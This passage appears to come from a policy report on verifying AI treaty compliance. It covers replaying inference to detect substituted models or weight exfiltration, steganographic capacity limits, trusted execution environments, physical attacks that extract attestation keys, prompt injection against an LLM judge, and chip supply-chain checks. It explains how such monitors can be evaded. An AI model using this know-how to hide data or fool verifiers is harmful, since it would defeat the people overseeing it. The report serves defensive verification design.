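The formula also assumes that the check flags every violation in the sample. If it flags only a share s of them, the chance of detection falls to 1 − (1 − s × p)^n. A check that misses half of all violations needs about 6,000 draws to reach the same chance of detection as a check that misses none and uses 3,000. At a violation rate of 0.1 per cent, a check that flags a fifth of violations has only a 45 per cent chance of detecting at least one in 3,000 draws.

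*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) estimates that checking 3,200 requests of 6,000 tokens each, on a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, would take about 3.8 × 10^18 operations, which three server CPUs could do in a day. Software that imitates a GPU's rounding would take at least ten times as much computation. The paper estimates that checking 3,200 requests would give a 96 per cent chance of catching at least one violation if the violation rate were 0.1 per cent.

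But the 3,200 requests come from only 50 *batches*, groups of 64 requests that the hardware processes together. Requests in one batch normally go through the same model, so an unapproved model would process whole batches. If it processed 0.1 per cent of batches, a random sample of 50 would have only about a 5 per cent chance of including one of them. The rival should instead take one request from each of 3,000 batches.

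### Why an honest replay can differ

Even if an approved model wrote the summary of the contract, a replay may produce a different one, including when it uses the same random numbers. At each position in the text, the model scores every token in its vocabulary, and the software uses random numbers to choose among the high-scoring ones. Those numbers come from a *seed*, a starting value that always produces the same sequence, so the replay can reuse them if the operator records the seed.

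The difference comes from rounding. GPUs use floating-point numbers, which keep only a fixed number of digits, so the order of addition can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and adding the other 4 again gives 1,000. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and adding 1,000 gives 1,008, which it rounds up to 1,010.

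A GPU splits sums of thousands of terms among parallel units. The order of the additions depends partly on the *kernel*, the small program that performs one operation. Software libraries choose kernels according to the shape of the data, which changes with the batch size. A software update can also introduce new kernels. GPU generations also differ in how they group additions in hardware and how they approximate functions such as exponentials.

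Most of these differences are too small to affect the text. But when two tokens have almost the same score, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and that choice affects every later token. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one large model, run 1,000 times on the same input with random sampling turned off, produced 80 different outputs.

To stop one swapped token from spoiling the rest of the comparison, the intermediary can feed the recorded text into the model and compute which token the model would have chosen next at each position. Because the whole text is already known, it can process all positions in parallel, which Karvonen and colleagues say is often three to five times as fast as generating the text.

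### Tolerating small differences

A verifier can deal with rounding by accepting small differences and looking for patterns that rounding cannot explain. DiFR, short for "divergence from reference", does this by replaying the computation with the same random seed. If the replay chooses the recorded token, that position counts as zero. Otherwise, it counts as the gap between the two tokens' final scores, up to a fixed maximum. The verifier averages these values over many tokens and compares the result with results from runs it knows to be honest.

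Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three models with 8 to 30 billion weights (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B). For each model, they generated about a million tokens in each of nine configurations, some honest and some not. With a shared seed, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched between honest machines. When the provider secretly used a cheaper version of the model with its weights rounded to four bits, 300 tokens were enough to distinguish it almost perfectly from the honest version.

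A second version of DiFR compares compressed copies of the model's internal values and needed only two tokens to detect the same substitution. But the operator has to save these values while the model runs, and the values can't prove that the model chose the text. An operator could write any answer, run the approved model over it afterwards and record valid internal values. Only a check on the chosen tokens would expose this.

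DiFR worked less well when the honest runs came from a mix of hardware. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, averaging the scores no longer reliably revealed a slight change in how randomly the software chose tokens, although other ways of combining the scores helped. The researchers also left one honest software package out of the main comparison for this model, because its rounding differences were about as large as those from a shortcut they wanted to detect. Somebody has to decide which differences count as honest noise, and two rival states might well disagree about that.

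The main experiments varied the precision, seed and sampling. They did not test a lightly retrained copy of an approved model, which is probably the substitution the rival in our example would fear most.

### How much can hide in the unexplained part

Any tolerance for an honest operator also lets a dishonest one encode information in its choice of tokens. As with the intermediary's own answers, the number of possibilities limits how much can be sent. A position where the check would accept m tokens can carry at most log₂(m) bits, whatever method the sender uses.

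*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) calculates this ceiling for a related problem, in which a thief who controls a company's servers tries to send the model's weights out inside ordinary answers. A separate, trusted server replays a random sample of the answers. It estimates how likely an honest run, with its rounding errors, would be to produce each token, and sorts the tokens into three classes. "Safe" tokens are plausible, "suspicious" tokens are implausible but still among the model's top few choices, and "dangerous" tokens are neither.

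The tests covered four models with 3 to 30 billion weights, using 500 prompts from real conversations and generating up to 500 tokens for each. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check cut the hidden capacity to less than 0.5 per cent of its unchecked level. Stealing one terabyte would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. It is less clear how often the check wrongly flags honest traffic, because the paper gives the rate as below 1 per cent in one place and 0.01 per cent in another.

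The result also depends on complete logs that nobody can alter, an honest replay server, and samples chosen secretly and at random. In the treaty case, the operator itself might want to send out the results of hidden work, but the same ceiling applies.

Cankaya and colleagues apply this result to a data centre the size of the one in our example. Qwen3-30B-A3B chooses among 151,936 tokens, so one token can carry at most about 17 bits. Half a per cent of 17 bits is a little under 0.1 bits, which they round up:

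0.1 bits per token × 2,000 tokens per second × 200,000 GPUs = 40 million bits per second.

At 40 megabits per second, a one-terabyte model would take about 2.3 days to leave the site. The same channel could carry 2.3 million tokens a second at 17 bits each, equal to the output of nearly 1,200 GPUs running an unapproved model. The estimate assumes that every GPU is working at full capacity and that the operator controls every answer, so real leakage should be lower. It also applies a figure from one fairly small model to a whole fleet. Even so, this ceiling is far higher than that of some other routes, such as faked hardware failures, which Cankaya and colleagues estimate could carry roughly 1,000 bits a day.

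### Combining weak evidence

Mismatches are common even in honest traffic. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, replayed honest answers from four models. Between 0.4 and 1.75 per cent of tokens failed to match, and depending on the model, 41 to 87 per cent of answers contained at least one mismatch. A rule that raised an alarm at the first token in the "dangerous" class flagged nearly every honest stream of 250 answers.

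Their own monitor keeps a running score that starts at 1. It first measures how often honest answers contain an unusually large mismatch. If this happens in at most 10 per cent of honest answers, the monitor could multiply its score by 2.8 after each answer with such a mismatch and by 0.8 after each answer without one. For an honest operator, the average factor is at most 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the score does not grow on average. If cheating raised the share of such answers to 40 per cent, the score would typically pass 200 after about 20 answers.

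The real monitor adjusts its factors as it runs, averages seven such scores for mismatches of different sizes, and raises the alarm when the average reaches 200. A score that starts at 1 and does not grow on average has at most a 1-in-200 chance of ever reaching 200. An unlucky calibration could add another 0.5 per cent, so the chance of any false alarm stays below 1 per cent however long the monitor runs, which is much better for the rival's analysts than 365 false alarms a year.

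In every test stream, the monitor caught a simple simulated attack that carried 0.10 to 0.18 bits per token, typically after 6 to 14 answers. A better-informed attack at lower rates was harder to catch. The monitor always caught this attack on one model at 0.026 bits per token, but never caught it within 250 answers on Qwen3-30B-A3B, even at 0.030. Across the fleet in our example, 0.030 bits per token would be 12 megabits per second. A treaty verifier would check far more than 250 answers, but the extra answers help only if the attack causes more large mismatches than the honest limit allows.

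The false-alarm guarantee also holds only while the model, the software and the mix of requests stay as they were during calibration, and a commercial operator changes these often. An operator that planned to cheat would want the honest baseline to be as noisy as possible, because noise makes cheating harder to detect. The rival should therefore insist on a say in how the two sides measure the baseline.

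### Replaying every bit

The alternative is to remove the noise, so that any mismatch counts as a failed check. In Cankaya's tests, replaying a computation with the same model, input, GPU type, software and batch size nearly always gave the same result to the last bit. Two separate cards of the same type also gave matching results. The tests ran two widely used inference programs, unmodified, on several kinds of NVIDIA GPU, with models from the Mistral, Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM families.

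The exceptions occurred only in some models with weights compressed to integers. They came from kernels that let parallel units add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. Switching to another kernel fixed the problem for one of these models, Qwen3 8B.

*EigenAI* (2026) reports similar results for a system with its own deterministic kernels. Outputs matched in every test on two machines with the same GPU type, even when the batch size varied by 20 per cent. They never matched between the A100 and the H100, two generations of NVIDIA GPU. The kernels slowed inference by about 1.8 per cent. These were small tests, with 10 or 20 batches per condition.

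For an exact replay, the operator has to record the following:

| Record | Why the replay needs it |
|---|---|
| GPU type | Each generation has its own order of addition and its own approximations |
| Exact weights, in the numerical format in use | Rounding the weights changes every later step |
| How the operator split the model across GPUs | The split can change the order of addition |
| Software versions and any custom kernels | An update can change which kernels run |
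| Batch size at every step | The batch size affects the choice of kernel |
| Seed and sampling settings | They determine which token the software picks from the scores |

If the hardware reads new prompts and generates answers in the same step, the log also needs the length and status of each request. Most entries rarely change, and the batch size adds only one whole number per step. Storing the model's internal values would take far too much space, so the operator can instead store a hash of the values at the last layer and last token. Nearly any change earlier in the computation would alter those values.

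A false entry in the log should then produce a mismatch, so the rival can test the operator's claims about its hardware and software as well as its model. This works much better with an exact replay than with an approximate one. When Cankaya replayed A100 computations on an H100, a different compression format stood out, but a false batch size could not be distinguished from hardware noise. Even exact replay can miss a false batch size, because some neighbouring sizes, such as four and five, occasionally gave identical results. This could conceal an extra, unreported request.

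Kernels whose results do not depend on batch size, such as those used by the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek, can make verification harder for the rival. The operator no longer has to log the batch size, but the outputs no longer contain evidence of it. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require kernels that leave such evidence.

The rival may have no GPUs of the right type that it trusts, so Cankaya wrote a program that imitates their rounding on ordinary CPUs. The program reproduced every bit of the results that four GPU types (A100, L40, L40S and H100) gave for separate blocks of a small model, Qwen3-4B. The known exception was very short inputs on the H100, where NVIDIA's software sometimes uses a kernel that the program doesn't cover. The program also matched the A100's results for the whole model on inputs of 32 and 250 tokens. It does not yet handle *mixture-of-experts* models,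 which use only part of their weights for each token and include most of the largest models. Several mixture-of-experts models did, however, give repeatable results on real GPUs.

Integer arithmetic avoids the rounding problem because whole numbers give the same sum in any order. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) reports identical results on CPUs and GPUs, but it compares the method's speed only with its own slow baseline and claims no advantage over ordinary optimised inference. The operator would also have to convert its models to integer arithmetic, which exact replay of existing software does not require.

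If exact replay works at full scale, the operator can no longer pass off hidden information as rounding error in the answers that the intermediary checks. The operator might still hide information through its choices, such as its choice of seed, because an exact replay accepts whatever seed the log contains. The plan should therefore specify how the operator generates its seeds.

### Work that sends nothing out

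A tap at the cluster boundary provides evidence only of data that crosses it. The operator could run an unapproved model inside the cluster and keep the results there, leaving no hash. Sending out a one-word result would leave almost no evidence. Cankaya and colleagues accept this limit and call for separate checks on how much computing the GPUs have done.

Cankaya's draft proposes *memory challenges* as an optional second source of evidence. The verifier's equipment requests a random piece of the data the operator says is in a server's memory, and times the reply. Reading local memory takes about a tenth of a microsecond, while fetching from another server takes one or two. A slow reply therefore suggests the memory holds something else. The verifier can also fill all free memory with random data and test random pieces of it, which leaves no room for a hidden model. For a group of a few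 hundred GPUs, this would take tens of minutes for the working memory and hours for the disks. According to the draft, nobody has shown that a network probe can distinguish one server's memory from another's.

### What is missing for training runs

The data centre in our example does only inference. Training is much harder to check, and the first difficulty is where to place the taps. With Cankaya's small inference units, the heaviest traffic stays inside each unit, and the taps handle mostly text and files. During training, GPUs across the whole cluster exchange huge amounts of data at every step, so either the boundary must enclose the entire cluster or the taps must keep up with its fastest internal links. The taps could copy a random sample of that traffic, but engineers are still testing whether simple optical splitters work at such speeds.

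Checking training also takes more storage than checking inference. To replay one request, the intermediary needs the model's weights, which many requests share, and perhaps a few hundred kilobytes of traffic. To replay one training step, it needs the complete state of the model just before that step. If a model has a trillion weights and the state takes 16 bytes per weight, each saved state is 16 terabytes, and saving every state in a run of 100,000 steps would take 1.6 million terabytes. The operator could save only every hundredth state, but the intermediary would then have to replay about 50 steps on average to reach the one it wanted to check.

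Sampling also loses much of its advantage. Suppose each training step processes 16 million tokens and uses 100 billion weights per token. Training takes about three times as much computation per token as inference, so replaying one step would take two and a half times as much computation as all 3,200 requests in the earlier estimate. To rule out tampering with 0.1 per cent of the steps, the intermediary would still have to replay about 3,000 of them, or 3 per cent of the whole run, even if the operator had saved every state. Cankaya wants verification as a whole to cost less than 10 per cent of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1 per cent.

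There is also no evidence yet that training replays would match exactly. Cankaya tested only inference. Training also involves calculating weight updates and combining results from many GPUs, and some common kernels for this work add numbers in an unpredictable order. DeepSeek already trains with repeatable versions of these kernels, but a verifier would still have to show that it could reproduce another party's training step from the records.

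## Using a commercial secure processor as the intermediary

The easiest intermediary to obtain is a processor with a trusted execution environment (TEE), which cloud companies already rent out. A TEE is an isolated area, of the kind Rowstron emulated, designed to let customers run a program on somebody else's machine without the owner being able to read the data or replace the program. Intel and AMD build TEEs into their server processors, and NVIDIA offers a version for its recent GPUs. If both states trusted such a processor, it could serve as the intermediary in the auditing environment.

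### From start-up to answer

Cloud companies usually run many customers' programs on one server. Each customer gets a *virtual machine*, which behaves like a separate computer, and a program called the *hypervisor* manages the virtual machines. On an ordinary server, the hypervisor can read every virtual machine's memory. Early TEEs such as Intel's SGX protected only a single program, had little memory and needed specially written software, as Gloria Z explains in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (2026). Newer TEEs, including Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine, so ordinary software can run in them with few changes.

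If the two states choose a processor of the newer kind, it creates a fresh encryption key when the virtual machine starts and encrypts everything it sends to the memory chips. The key stays inside the processor, which destroys it at shutdown. The hypervisor can still see which addresses the program uses and when, but it can't read what they contain.

The next step is *measurement*. Software loads in layers, from the *firmware* (the low-level software that starts the hardware) through the operating system to the program. Each layer hashes the next one before handing over control, and the hardware records the hashes. If the operator changes a single byte of the program, the recorded hash changes.

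The processor then produces an *attestation*, a signed report that contains the measurement. The signing key traces back to secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into the chip, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate confirming that the key belongs to a genuine chip. Each state sends a random number for the processor to include in the report, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. The report also contains a public encryption key that the TEE created at start-up. Only that TEE can decrypt data encrypted with this key.

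The measurement alone shows the states only that some fixed program is running. To find out which one, they need a *reproducible build*, a way of compiling the source code that gives everyone exactly the same file. Each state can then build the agreed program itself, calculate the measurement and compare it with the one in the report. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) point out in *Double Blind Evals* that a single honest builder who publishes a different result is enough to expose a substituted program.

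The operator should keep the traffic and weights encrypted and send the TEE the decryption keys only after the report has passed this check. The rival should do the same with any hidden tests. Gloria Z warns that if a system accepts data earlier, there is a period when nobody outside has confirmed what is running.

Finally, the program carries out the signed plan and releases an answer in the permitted format. The program enforces the limit on the output. The processor guarantees only that the approved program is running, so it would not stop that program from leaking data.

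### Extending the protection to GPUs

Large models run on GPUs, which have their own memory outside the CPU's control. NVIDIA's H100 was the first GPU with its own TEE. It has an identity key and produces its own attestation. The program in the CPU's TEE checks that attestation, sets up an encrypted link to the GPU, and can attach the GPU's attestation to its own. Trask and colleagues report a slowdown of less than 5 per cent, citing an NVIDIA article.

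GPU protection is less mature than CPU protection. Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues note in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025) that the H100 and its successor, the H200, lack the CPU's protection for data in memory. These GPUs also have no way to ensure that nothing remains from one job to the next, so users have to isolate the machine from the outside and switch it off and on between jobs.

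A large model also may not fit on a single GPU. A trillion eight-bit weights take up a terabyte, and a standard H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the weights alone would need 13 H100s. The protected area then has to include every GPU and every link between them, and the timing of messages on those links could reveal something about the model.

Exact replay requires the same type of GPU that ran the original computation, and the operator's GPUs may not have a TEE. In that case, the intermediary could run Cankaya's rounding program inside a CPU's TEE, but this would take much more computation.

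### Everyone both sides must trust

A TEE is supposed to remove the need to trust the machine's owner, but it brings in several other parties.

| Party | What both states rely on it to do | How it could betray them |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Isolate and encrypt memory correctly | Build in a secret way to read the memory |
| Factory | Make the chip as designed and keep no copy of its secrets | Alter the circuits or copy the secrets |
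| Firmware signer | Sign only sound versions of the lowest-level software | Sign a version that leaks |
| Holder of the certification keys | Certify only genuine chips | Certify a fake chip, which can then vouch for any program |
| Cloud operator or other host | Keep attackers away from the hardware | Attack the hardware or study the traffic's timing |
| Author of the program | Write a program that does only what the plan allows | Hide a leak or a loophole in it |

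One company can fill several of these roles. Intel, for example, designs its processors, supplies their firmware and certifies their keys. Gloria Z finds the certification keys hardest to accept, because anyone who controls them can produce a valid attestation for any program without having the chip.

Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American. If the operator in our example were Chinese, it would have to believe that no American agency had a way to read its weights. If the operator were American and the rival Chinese, the rival would have to believe that nobody had helped the operator forge an attestation. Gloria Z thinks relying only on vendors from one country is probably unacceptable.

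Outsiders cannot rebuild the lowest layers of firmware because the code is secret. Trask and colleagues argue that this is tolerable because the attestation identifies the firmware version and every user of the hardware gets the same one, so a cloud operator cannot target a particular customer. The argument is much weaker against a government that can order the vendor to sign a special version.

Mistakes in the program can defeat the arrangement even if nobody breaks the encryption. If the program's author leaves remote login switched on, an administrator can change the code after the attestation. The measurement may also omit something important, such as a setting that changes what the program does without changing its hash. Gloria Z reports that the security firm Trail of Bits emphasised this problem in its audit of WhatsApp's TEE-based system.

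### What pilots have shown

In 2024, the UK AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute), the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for computing on other people's private data, tried out a joint evaluation. It was meant to let Anthropic keep a model private and the institute keep its test questions private. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the partners used GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, in place of a private model, and five rows from a biology dataset called CAMEL-bio in place of private test questions.

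Each side supplied a made-up version of its files so a researcher could write the test without seeing the originals. Both sides then reviewed and signed the code. The encrypted files went to a TEE on Microsoft's cloud, with an AMD processor and an H100, and only the researcher who had started the test received the result. The process took 28 minutes with everyone on a call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took 71 seconds of that time. The researcher could see the model's full architecture, which a company would normally want to hide.

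OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that this pilot missed the central milestone because neither side entrusted a real secret to the system. The pilot did show that two organisations could agree on a computation and run it together, but nobody tried to attack the hardware.

Tests with real secrets began in 2026. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small commercial model with secret weights. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) supplied unpublished prompts on subjects such as weapons and self-harm from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own prompts about harmful content. The TEE combined an Intel processor and one H100 on Google's cloud. According to *Piloting the world's first double-blind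 AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), the evaluators could not see the weights and Google could not see the prompts.

The evidence that the prompts stayed hidden from Google is weaker than it sounds. Trask and colleagues had planned for both sides to inspect the code, with any hidden parts limited to a list of harmless operations that cannot send data out. Rewriting Gemini's software to fit this rule would have taken too much work, so some of the code stayed secret, and AVERI accepted this. The machine was also in Google's own cloud, outsiders could not reproduce the exact build of its operating system, and a Google service signed and checked the attestation. This setup may be good enough to stop test questions from getting into training data by accident, but it would not stop a company determined to read them.

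AVERI's staff also decrypted and judged the model's replies themselves, so the pilot did not test the narrow pass-or-fail output that a treaty would need.

The prototype that runs signed plans uses an openly available language model in a trusted execution environment (TEE) rented from a company called Tinfoil. In one example, a user uploads her chat messages, and an AI company may ask only what share of them concerns work and what share is personal. The program checks that the question is within the agreed scope, sorts the messages and releases only the totals. A log records signatures, verdicts and appeals, but no private text.

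The prototype is a demonstration and is not secure. Anyone can sign in as both parties and see each party's data without attacking the processor, and a restart can erase the plans and the data.

### Services already in use

Commercial services have gone further than the pilots. Gloria Z describes systems from Apple, WhatsApp, Google and Tinfoil that process users' AI requests inside TEEs. The user's app automatically checks the attestation, then opens an encrypted connection to the TEE. Companies can also publish every software version in a public log, which makes it harder to give a targeted user a version with a back door. Anthropic and the security company Irregular have published a design for using TEEs to protect both model weights and users' data.

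Gloria Z hopes that treaty verification could build on this work, because companies have commercial reasons to make their systems easier to audit. But a business gains little from defending its service against a hostile state that can access the hardware before it is installed.

These services also verify less than the rival needs to know, because an attestation covers one virtual machine and the host can start another on the same server to run an unapproved model. Gloria Z estimates that 1 per cent of the GPUs in a 10,000-GPU data centre, each performing 10^15 operations per second, could reach 10^24 operations in about 100 days. A treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sets its strict threshold at 10^24 operations. In our 200,000-GPU data centre, 1 per cent would be 2,000 GPUs, which could reach that threshold in less than six days. Even if every declared server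 ran in a TEE, the rival would still need network taps and a separate account of how much computing the GPUs had done.

### When the program is a language model

Ordinary code can compare hashes and replay a computation, but it is much worse at judging whether a customer was asking for help with a weapon. Shumailov and colleagues propose giving such questions to a language model inside a *Trusted Capable Model Environment*. The parties agree on the model, its instructions, and the permitted inputs and outputs. The model must keep nothing from one case to the next and have no way to send information out except through the permitted outputs.

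In one example, a regulator wants to know whether a business stores personal data unsafely. A model reads the business's code and database and may answer only "yes" or "no". In another, a public model reads the secret parts of a program that is about to run in a TEE and checks them against the user's concerns. Such a check might have given AVERI some assurance about the Gemini code it could not inspect.

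However, the assurance would depend on the model's judgement. Shumailov and colleagues accept that nobody can fully prove such a system correct, because instructions in ordinary language do not define an exact function. They also tested Gemini 1.5 Flash on a task that does have an exact answer, checking whether any two linked points in a three-coloured network shared a colour. Its accuracy was 35 per cent on 1,000 random networks. When it approved a colouring, it was right 83 per cent of the time, but it approved only 14 per cent of the valid ones.

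That model is now old, and current ones would probably do far better. But it wrote correct checking code more often than it gave correct verdicts, which is a good reason to leave the model only questions of meaning, as the plan does.

A harder problem is that the operator controls much of what the model reads, so it could plant text that the model follows as if it were an instruction (a *prompt injection*). Both states will want to examine the judge, so it should be an open model, but then the operator can test injections on its own copy until one works. Attestation would not detect this, because it would show only that the agreed model had run, not whether planted text had decided the verdict.

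The plan could name five models and have the TEE choose one at random for each check. An injection that works on only one model would get through ten checks in a row about once in ten million attempts. If the same text works on all five, choosing at random doesn't help. Each state could also put its own secret filter in front of the model to look for injections, as long as the filter could read the data but release almost nothing.

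Using newer models for later challenges also helps, because the operator has to plant the text before it can practise on the model that will judge the record. This does not help with documents the operator supplies during an appeal, because by then it may know which model will read them.

### Physical attacks on current processors

So far we have assumed that the processor is secure. In 2025, two groups of researchers showed that a person with physical access can defeat the main commercial TEEs cheaply. All three of their attacks place a small device, called an *interposer*, on the path that data takes across the motherboard between the processor and its memory chips.

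Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM. A team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and van Schaik LLC developed the other two, *WireTap* (Seto, Duran and colleagues, 2025) and *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues).

| Attack | Products affected | What the attacker needs | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, on servers with DDR4 memory | Physical access and about $50 of hardware | Access to protected memory, including Intel attestation keys |
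| WireTap | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon servers with DDR4 memory | Physical access and an interposer costing at most about $1,000 | Protected secrets, including attestation keys |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6, and AMD SEV-SNP on Zen 5, with DDR5 memory | Physical access, control of the operating system and less than $1,000 of equipment | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from a program protected by AMD's TEE |

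The cost matters because defenders of TEEs had often argued that such attacks needed expensive laboratory equipment. Chuang and colleagues cite an earlier figure of about $170,000 and say a hobbyist could build their version with second-hand parts.

An attacker with a stolen Intel key can sign an attestation for any program, even on a machine with no protection, and the report will still pass as coming from a fully updated processor. Chuang and colleagues also presented an NVIDIA attestation from another computer as their own, which let them pass the check while running GPU work without protection. In our example, the rival would see valid reports from both the CPU and the GPU even though the approved program had never run.

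The weakness is that the affected servers, by design, always encrypt the same data at the same memory location to the same result, so an observer can learn from the repetition. Intel's older TEEs for personal computers had stronger protection but could cover only 512 megabytes of memory. Intel gave up some of that protection to reach a terabyte. It has indicated that it cannot fix the encryption hardware with a software update, and Chuang and colleagues expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

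Intel and AMD say their TEEs are not meant to resist physical attacks. Intel kept this position after the third attack, in its security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025). It recommends an optional integrity check in its newer processors against attacks like Battering RAM, but TEE.fail works on the same processor generations. AMD plans no firmware update, according to the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*.

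Firmware fixes have not always lasted. Battering RAM defeats the firmware defences that vendors introduced against an earlier attack, BadRAM, according to TU Graz's *Past the Perimeter* (2026), the abstract of a talk on both attacks.

Software attacks are a separate danger because they need no interposer. Gloria Z mentions several that extract secrets through features such as the processor's speed and voltage controls. Vendors can often patch these vulnerabilities, though the patches sometimes reduce performance. A treaty would face a conflict over the counters that record how hard a processor is working. They could help the rival measure undeclared computing, but researchers have also used them to extract secrets from AMD's TEE.

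### When the owner is the likely attacker

The vendors' position makes sense for an ordinary cloud customer. A large cloud company has locked cages and cameras, and it would lose much of its business if customers learned that it had attacked their machines. So the customer mainly fears a rogue technician. KU Leuven lists maintenance staff and large-scale government surveillance as possible routes to the hardware.

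In our example, the operator owns the building, employs the guards and cooperates with its government. It may have had the processors for months before anyone designated them for auditing. Physical access by a hostile party is therefore the normal case, and the damage depends on who that party is:

- If the operator holds the machine, it can forge attestations and send the rival false answers. It can also read the rival's hidden tests. Its own weights are not at risk from this attack, because it already has them.
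- If the rival holds the machine, it can take the weights and customer data.
- If a company in a third country holds the machine, both guarantees depend on that company resisting bribes and threats from either state.

Chuang and colleagues suggest that users accept attestations only from particular processors in places they know to be secure, and some blockchain projects are already adopting such checks. Flashbots, which works on one of the systems that TEE.fail affected, replied that the researchers had attacked a laboratory copy and that its production system already restricts operators to prevent such an attack.

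Two states could do something similar by registering the identity of each processor in the auditing environment, locking the machines in a sealed enclosure, and having guards from both sides watch it. Without registration, the operator could extract a key from any processor of the same type, anywhere in the country, and use it to vouch for a machine outside the enclosure.

The protection would also have to begin before the operator first received the processor. Otherwise, the operator could steal a key before the enclosure was sealed, and even a perfect seal would not stop that key from working until the vendor revoked it. According to KU Leuven, Battering RAM leaves no trace.

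Guards cannot leave the server unattended for long, because an attack such as TEE.fail can take only minutes. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) includes an account that puts TEE.fail at three minutes, while *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* puts it at about 15. Cameras and continuous guarding can stop somebody from opening the server, whereas a seal can usually only reveal afterwards that somebody opened it.

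The machine should be kept at the operator's site, with the rival's inspectors checking the seals. If they find a broken seal, they can reject the recent answers and demand that the operator repeat the checks, but nobody could undo a theft of weights.

An enclosure gives no protection against a back door in the chip or a forged certificate. It also duplicates much of what the TEE does. If both states guard the machine from delivery onwards and watch each other load the software, they could use an ordinary computer for the examination, and the TEE would be an additional barrier.

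### Which parties could rely on it

A company and a friendly auditor can reasonably use a commercial TEE now if they rent it from a cloud company that neither of them controls. The auditor has little reason to risk its reputation by bribing a technician, and the processor's maker has little to gain from helping either side. The main work is to review the program and confirm that the measurement covers all of it. The Gemini pilot would have given much better evidence if another company had hosted the TEE and someone other than Google had checked the attestation.

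A TEE is less suitable when a national regulator is checking a company under its jurisdiction. The company should not host the machine, because it could gain from false answers. But the regulator can require an independent host, inspect the site and punish tampering, so a TEE may suffice for routine checks. Two competing companies should be more careful with the weights of their best models. Weights worth billions could be stolen with equipment that costs less than $1,000, so their security would depend almost entirely on the honesty of the host's staff.

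Two rival states cannot rely on today's commercial TEEs alone. At least one of them would have to trust processors and certification keys from companies under the other's influence, and whichever side held the machine could attack it. They could still put a TEE inside a jointly guarded enclosure, as long as neither the secrecy of the weights nor the correctness of the answer depended on the TEE.

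## Building a processor or data centre that both sides trust

Commercial secure processors depend on trust in the manufacturer, as Bellemare notes in *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024), and two rival states are unlikely to share that trust. Gloria Z thinks the biggest problem with TEEs in AI governance is that outsiders can't audit the hardware. The two states could try to solve this by building a processor together, or by watching its manufacture closely enough that both trust it. If that worked, the operator could give its weights to this one device and the rival could believe the device's answer.

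### From the design to the delivered chip

A chip starts as code that describes what its circuits should do. Software tools turn the code into a *layout*, which fixes the shape and position of every transistor and wire, and a factory builds the layout on silicon in layers. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) explains that most chip design companies no longer own a leading factory and send their layouts to a contractor, called a *foundry*. These companies depend on others to protect the files, printing masks and silicon wafers from tampering, and to follow the layout exactly.

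Both states would need to read the whole design. They could not do this for most existing chips, because designers license blocks of circuitry from other companies. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Backdoors*, an expert notes that outsiders learn little about the security of those blocks. The states would also have to agree on the tools that turn the design's code into a layout, since a malicious tool could add a circuit that appears nowhere in the code. Each state could run the agreed tools on its own computers and compare the layouts, as with a reproducible build. A tool with a hidden flaw would give both states the same bad layout, so each should also use a tool of its own to check that the layout does what the code describes.

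*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) proposes inspectors, cameras, staff interviews and stock audits at chip factories, and rates this as highly feasible in less than a year. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) adds that few companies can make advanced chips and that inspectors could stay at their factories permanently. Inspectors can count chips and check which product a factory is making, but they would find it much harder to confirm that every layer of a particular chip matches the layout, because machines do the work out of sight, over hundreds of steps. Using a domestic factory doesn't guarantee that chips are free of tampering either, as another expert in the *Chip Backdoors* article expects foreign spies to find ways to pressure people there too.

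The finished chips then have to reach the data centre. Many chips carry a unique electronic number. Cankaya's *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips* describes a scheme in which everyone who handles a chip signs its number when passing it on. The signatures show who held the chip but not whether any holder altered it, so the states would also want sealed containers and escorts from both sides.

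### Taking random chips apart

Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors evaluate the design and then confirm that a few randomly chosen chips match it. If the states choose the sample after delivery, the inspection also covers tampering in transit.

Suppose the foundry delivers 1,000 chips. The states draw lots to choose 100 chips to take apart and ten others to install in the auditing environment. A saboteur who cannot predict the draw would have to alter about 67 chips for an even chance that at least one is installed. The chance that none of those 67 would be dismantled is less than one in 1,000.

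For a treaty on AI chips in general, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) sets the looser goal of detecting many chips that lack the required features. The auditing environment needs a stricter test because a single bad chip there could compromise one of the states. But it needs very few chips, so the states can destroy ten for every one they install.

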